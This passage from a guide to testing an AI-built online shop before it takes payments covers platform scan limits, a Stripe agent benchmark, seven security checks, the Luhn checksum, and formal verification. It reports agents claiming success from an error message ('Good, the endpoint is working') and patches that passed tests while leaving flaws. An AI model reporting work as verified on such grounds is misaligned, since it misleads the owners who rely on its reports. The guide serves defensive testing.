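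The wording on screen can encourage too much trust. Lovable's *Security view* explains that "No issues found" means only that the last scan found nothing. Before a shop takes real payments, Lovable runs a "readiness check", which looks for a privacy policy, terms of service, a refund policy and genuine content. A merchant could easily assume from the name that it also covers security. Lovable repeatedly warns that passing its checks doesn't prove an application is secure, but the warnings are in documentation that the candle seller may never open.

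Even a thorough general check can't judge whether the right employees have access to orders, since that too depends on the owner's rules.

Platforms could reduce the danger by telling the owner in plain language what they did not check. A platform might write, "We checked whether strangers can read your database. We did not check your prices, your refunds or what your staff can see." The owner would then at least know which parts of the shop still need testing.

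## Checking the finished site before it takes payments

An owner who tests the finished shop will probably start by buying something. A successful purchase shows only that the checkout works for a customer who behaves as expected.

### When an error message looks like success

Agents also test their own work, and can misread the results. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho, March 2026) describes a benchmark that Stripe built to test whether agents can connect software to its payment system unaided. Most of its 11 environments resemble a business's project before that work begins, with code, databases and test keys. The agents could use a terminal, a browser and a search tool for Stripe's documentation.

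Some tasks involved only the server, such as moving to a newer version of Stripe's software. In others, the agents also had to rebuild the checkout page and buy something in the browser. The remaining tasks were exercises on a single Stripe product. In one, the agents had to work out which settings had produced 20 ready-made checkout pages, and they got over 80% of the settings right.

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that combined a server and a checkout page, and GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises. Newer models would probably do better. But Liang and Ho point out that a mostly correct payment integration is a failure, and an average of 92% doesn't show how many integrations were completely correct. They describe no attacks on the finished code, so the scores measure only whether payments work and can't be used to judge security.

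After upgrading Stripe's software, some agents tested the result with invented data, such as a customer who didn't exist. The server returned error 400, which means it rejected the request as invalid, and one agent concluded, "Good, the endpoint is working". But a server that mishandled every real customer could have returned the same error. In a more successful run, the agent created test data first and used that.

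A poorly designed test can make an unsafe shop look safe. If an agent sends the shop a false payment notification and the shop rejects it, the shop may have detected the forgery, or the agent may have made up an order number that doesn't exist. To tell the difference, the tester should pair each forbidden action with a permitted one that is as similar as possible. If a genuine notification marks an order as paid and a forged one of the same form doesn't, the shop is probably checking signatures.

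For some tasks, Stripe's automatic graders also looked up the payment in Stripe's records. A shop owner can do the same by signing in to the gateway's website, which lists test payments and their amounts.

### Seven checks on a test copy

The owner should run these checks on a test copy, which is a second installation of the same version of the shop with its own database, invented customers and the gateway's test keys. Nobody should enter a real card there or try these attacks on anyone else's site, including the gateway's.

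| Check | Pass | Fail | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make a test payment and see who receives the card number | Only the gateway's server receives it | The shop's server receives it, even if it only passes it on | The owner, if the gateway has its own page |
| 2. Search the database, logs and backups for the number | At most the last four digits turn up | The full number or the security code turns up | A helper |
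| 3. Try to open one customer's order as another | The shop refuses | Any detail of the other order appears | The owner |
| 4. Open the admin page while signed out | A login page appears | Orders appear, or a staff function works | The owner for the page, a helper for the functions behind it |
| 5. Change the price on its way to the server | The gateway's record shows the full price, or the shop refuses | The gateway's record shows the lower price | A helper |
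| 6. Send a false payment notification | The order stays unpaid | The order becomes paid | A helper |
| 7. Look for secret keys | Visitors can find only the publishable key | A secret key is in the browser's code or the public project files | The owner for a first look, a helper for the rest |

The card number check comes first because failing it usually means redesigning the checkout, after which the owner would have to repeat the other checks. The helper can be a programmer or a coding agent, preferably one running in a new session and on a different model from the one that built the shop. An agent should show what it sent, what came back and what changed in the shop's records, because it may report "all tests passed" on the basis of an error message alone.

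#### Following the card number

If customers pay on the gateway's own page, the owner can check the address bar while entering the test card number. With Stripe, it normally shows checkout.stripe.com. The gateway's domain must come at the end of the site name, just before the first single slash, because anyone can create an address that starts with "stripe.com".

If the card form appears on the shop's own page, the owner can check where the card number goes using the browser's developer tools, which open with F12 in most browsers on a PC. The "Network" tab lists each request the browser sends, the server that receives it, and the data it contains. The shop fails the check if any request to its own address contains the card number. A form that the agent wrote can pass by sending the number straight to the gateway, but the shop then has to complete the longer PCI DSS questionnaire.

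For the second check, the helper should make a new backup after the purchase and open it before searching, since searching a compressed file may find nothing. The helper then searches for Stripe's usual test number, 4242 4242 4242 4242, with and without the spaces. Other gateways have their own test numbers. Encryption can also hide a stored number from the search, which is another reason to do the first check.

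Failing to find the card number is convincing only if the search could have found it. Before paying, the owner can put a made-up word such as "zebracandle" in the delivery address, then visit a page of that name on the shop's site. Most servers will log the visit. If the search finds the word in the database, the backup and the logs but doesn't find the card number, the helper was at least looking in the right places.

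#### How scanners recognize a card number

In a shop that has already opened, nobody knows which card numbers to search for. Scanners look for any sequence of digits of the right length that passes a checksum called the Luhn check. The steps are:

1. Starting from the right, leave the first digit alone, double the second, leave the third, and so on.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
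3. Add everything up. The number passes if the sum is divisible by 10.

In 4242 4242 4242 4242, the eight 2s stay as they are and add up to 16. The eight 4s are doubled to 8s and add up to 64. The total is 80, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. The checksum is meant to catch typing errors. If a customer mistypes the last digit as 3, the total is 81 and the number fails.

Passing the checksum doesn't prove that a number belongs to a card. For any 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the whole number pass, so about one in ten random 16-digit numbers does. If a shop stores 5,000 parcel-tracking numbers of that length, a scanner could report around 500 of them as cards. Good scanners reduce these false matches by also checking whether the first digits belong to a card company. They can still miss encrypted card numbers, and security codes have no checksum.

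#### Orders and staff pages

For the third check, the owner places two orders under different names, opens the second customer's link in a private browser window, and changes the order number in the address to the first customer's. If the link also contains a long random code, the owner leaves the code unchanged, because a poorly built site may check that it is valid but not which order it belongs to. If customers have accounts, the owner signs in as the second customer and pastes in the first customer's link.

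To check the admin pages, the owner copies the address of the page that lists orders, signs out and opens it in a private window. A login page should appear, but that doesn't prove that the functions behind it are safe. A helper should record the request that marks an order as sent, confirm that it works for a signed-in employee, and repeat it without the login. If the browser queries the database directly, as in the leaking Lovable applications, the helper should also try to retrieve all orders from the database without signing in.

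#### Prices, notifications and keys

To test whether a customer can alter the price, the helper has to change the request the browser sends, then check the amount in the payment gateway's records. Editing the price shown on the page may not test this, because the browser often sends a separate copy of the price. The same check should include an order for a negative quantity, such as minus three candles.

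To test whether the site rejects a false payment notification, the helper creates two orders and pays for one with the test card. The site should mark that order as paid, which shows that genuine notifications arrive. The helper then sends a message in the same format, but without a valid signature, about the other order, which must stay unpaid.

Stripe's secret test keys begin with "sk_test_" and its live ones with "sk_live_". The owner can use the browser's developer tools to search for both in the code that the site sends to visitors. If the project's code is public, a helper should search its history too. Deleting an exposed key from the current version leaves it in older ones, so the owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

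### What scanners and AI reviewers catch

Conventional scanners look for known patterns of error, such as an outdated package or a database command built from a customer's text. An O'Reilly article about software requirements cites a 2024 study that ran five code scanners on 815 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The scanners missed 22% of the changes entirely, and 76% of their warnings about vulnerable functions were unrelated to the actual flaw.

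The article concludes that no AI reviewer will catch flaws such as a missing permission check without knowing what the code was supposed to do. For example, the code for deleting a record may be tidy and safe from malicious text, yet let any logged-in user delete anyone's data, because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so.

That conclusion is too strong. The AI auditors that Deng and colleagues used found hundreds of access-control flaws in live applications, even though the owners hadn't explained who should have access. A model can infer that strangers shouldn't read a shop's orders. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes serious flaws that an AI prompt found in the company's own software after its scanners and manual reviews had missed them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models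 to find violations of a program's unstated rules, and the simplest worked best. The O'Reilly argument still holds for rules that differ between businesses, such as which employees may see customers' phone numbers.

AI reviewers are especially good at finding flaws that make a program crash. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer of a large program-analysis tool describes receiving 372 AI-written vulnerability reports. The maintainer spotted no false alarms, even though the code had already been scanned and tested for years. The reports included crash logs and steps for reproducing the problem. A page that shows a customer someone else's order doesn't crash, so the reviewer has to judge whether its behavior is wrong.

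False alarms were more common in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Only about 56% of the suspected flaws were real, and the candle seller couldn't have told which ones. The audit seems to have missed few real flaws, which is encouraging for AI review. But it was far more thorough than the review in the same team's later experiment, where a general request to review changes hardly helped.

#### Would a second model help?

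In LSCBench, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 44.0% of the 450 tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best model alone. The models often succeeded on different tasks. All six succeeded on only 19 tasks. The top two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both succeeded on 62, and only one of them succeeded on another 100.

Wu and colleagues infer that having a second model review the first model's code would prevent more flaws than using either model alone, although the models in their study wrote programs separately and did not review each other's. The inference is plausible because a model that can avoid a flaw in its own code may also recognize it in another's. The 44.0% figure also depends on someone being able to pick out the secure program when the models' results differ. The researchers did this with hidden security tests that the shop owner doesn't have.

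Part of the gain may come from having six attempts, because one model trying six times would probably also succeed at least once on more tasks than it does in a single try. To measure how well the models review code, researchers could give each model the others' programs, both secure and insecure, and count the flaws it finds and its false alarms.

#### Repairs and specialists

After any repair, the owner should repeat all seven checks. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities in a range of simulated situations. Few repairs blocked every known attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose complex flaws, so a missing login check on a small shop's website should be easier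 to repair.

A small shop that uses the gateway's page, has no customer accounts and passes all seven checks may not need a specialist. An owner should pay for one if the business must handle card numbers itself, or if the site has features that can go wrong in more ways, such as saved cards, refunds or several levels of staff access. The same applies if a check fails again after a repair, or if nobody can do the checks marked for a helper. The specialist should get the written specification along with the code, and the price should include a second test after the repairs. If the specialist's work costs more than the custom site is worth, renting a shop from an established platform is the better choice.

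### Proving that the code is correct

All these checks try a limited number of attacks. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that the code meets a stated specification in every case the specification covers, and a computer checks the proof. For the candle shop, the specification might be that no sequence of clicks, messages and failures can leave an order marked as paid unless the gateway has received the full price.

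Proving that software is secure used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build with. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the scale of the work.

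The libraries already had small test programs that feed them unusual data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these programs, run on a modeled computer, will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing can only sample those inputs. But a shop could meet the same standard and still show every order to strangers, because it could do so without crashing.

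A proof also relies on the software that runs the code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a data-compression program verified with the proof system Lean and found a memory flaw in Lean's runtime, which the program needs to run.

#### A restaurant's card payments

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes applying formal methods to a restaurant's payment software. Dubray owns the Thai restaurant, in Washington State, and built the software with Claude. The cash register, the card terminal and the payment company must agree on whether a customer has paid, even if messages between them arrive late or get lost.

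AI agents built a simplified model of the software, and a program called TLC examined every situation the model could reach. The core payment process met its specification, but the audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. The most serious arises when an employee cancels a payment while the request to charge the card is still on its way to the terminal. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet, so when the request arrives, the customer taps the card and the payment company takes the money for an order the register shows as cancelled.

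Another gap involved banks that approve only part of a payment. In simulated runs of the real code, the register recorded charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. An ordinary test purchase wouldn't have revealed this, because the test card pays in full.

Those runs used a simulated payment company from the same project as the register's code. Dubray then sent a repeated payment request to the payment company's real test system. The reply put the payment's identifier in a different place from where the code and the simulator expected it, so a recovery procedure could never run. Testing against the simulator couldn't have exposed this because the simulator contained the same error, so the candle shop's owner should insist on the gateway's own test system, even if the agent offers to simulate one. *HoldSpec*, a formal model of the money that banks set aside for merchants,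 also depends on outside testing, because the payment company's code is not available to compare with the model (*HoldSpec*, 2026).

The agents' first repair issued refunds automatically. Dubray removed this because it would have let every employee issue refunds. No model of the software had included a restriction on who could do so. Claude models wrote, audited and repaired the code, so they may share blind spots that nobody has found. But most of the important findings reflect badly on Dubray's own software, which makes them more believable.

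#### What would the proof be about?

Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that most software has no good specification to verify it against. It notes that the field's successes, such as compilers and cryptographic libraries, have precise purposes that everyone agrees on, while most other systems have documents, tests and habits that contradict each other. When Galois asks clients whether their software should allow some unusual behavior, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

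Specifications are hard to write even for small programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Even a perfect proof shows only that the code meets its specification, including any mistakes in it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

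*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, another Galois article, is more hopeful that cheap proofs could make much more software secure. The two views are compatible. Nobody can write a complete specification of a candle shop, but the rule about paid orders is short, and every shop could use it. A payment gateway could build a small order-handling component, prove that it follows the rule, and give it to every merchant. The proof wouldn't cover the admin page or settle the owner's refund policy. The first Galois article concludes, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want", and recommends looking for specifications that are as immediately useful as test cases. Each test case is a small, partial specification, and the owner's seven checks are of the same kind.

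### When to open, wait or close

The shop is ready to take payments if:

- the exact version about to go live has passed all seven checks, each with a permitted action that worked;
- the agent's list of unfinished work contains nothing about logins, permissions, payments or customer data;
- the owner has completed the gateway's sign-up and asked the bank which PCI DSS steps apply;
- a named person will install updates and read the gateway's warnings.

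After switching to the live keys, the owner should repeat the signed-out admin check and the search for secret keys, because the live site has its own settings. The owner can then make a small purchase with their own card to see whether real payments arrive, and refund it on the gateway's website.

The owner should delay the opening if any check has failed, if a repair has not gone through all the checks, or if nobody could do one of the checks, which is common with false notifications and backups. Meanwhile, the site can display the candles and take orders by email, and the owner can send customers a payment link from the gateway.

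A shop that is already open should stop taking payments at once if a customer's full card number or security code turns up anywhere on its systems. It should also stop if strangers can read orders or use staff functions, or if customers report an unfamiliar payment page. If a secret key has leaked, the owner should cancel it first, since a thief can use it without the website.

Unpublishing the site may not be enough. If browsers connect directly to the database, strangers may still be able to read it after the pages have gone, so the owner or the host must shut off access to it too. Nobody should wipe the server or delete the logs, because investigators will need them to work out whose data has leaked. The owner should call the gateway and the bank the same day, and find out how soon the law requires a report. In the European Union, the owner generally has 72 hours after discovering a personal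 data breach to report it to the regulator. The shop should reopen only after somebody has found the cause, repaired it and repeated every check.
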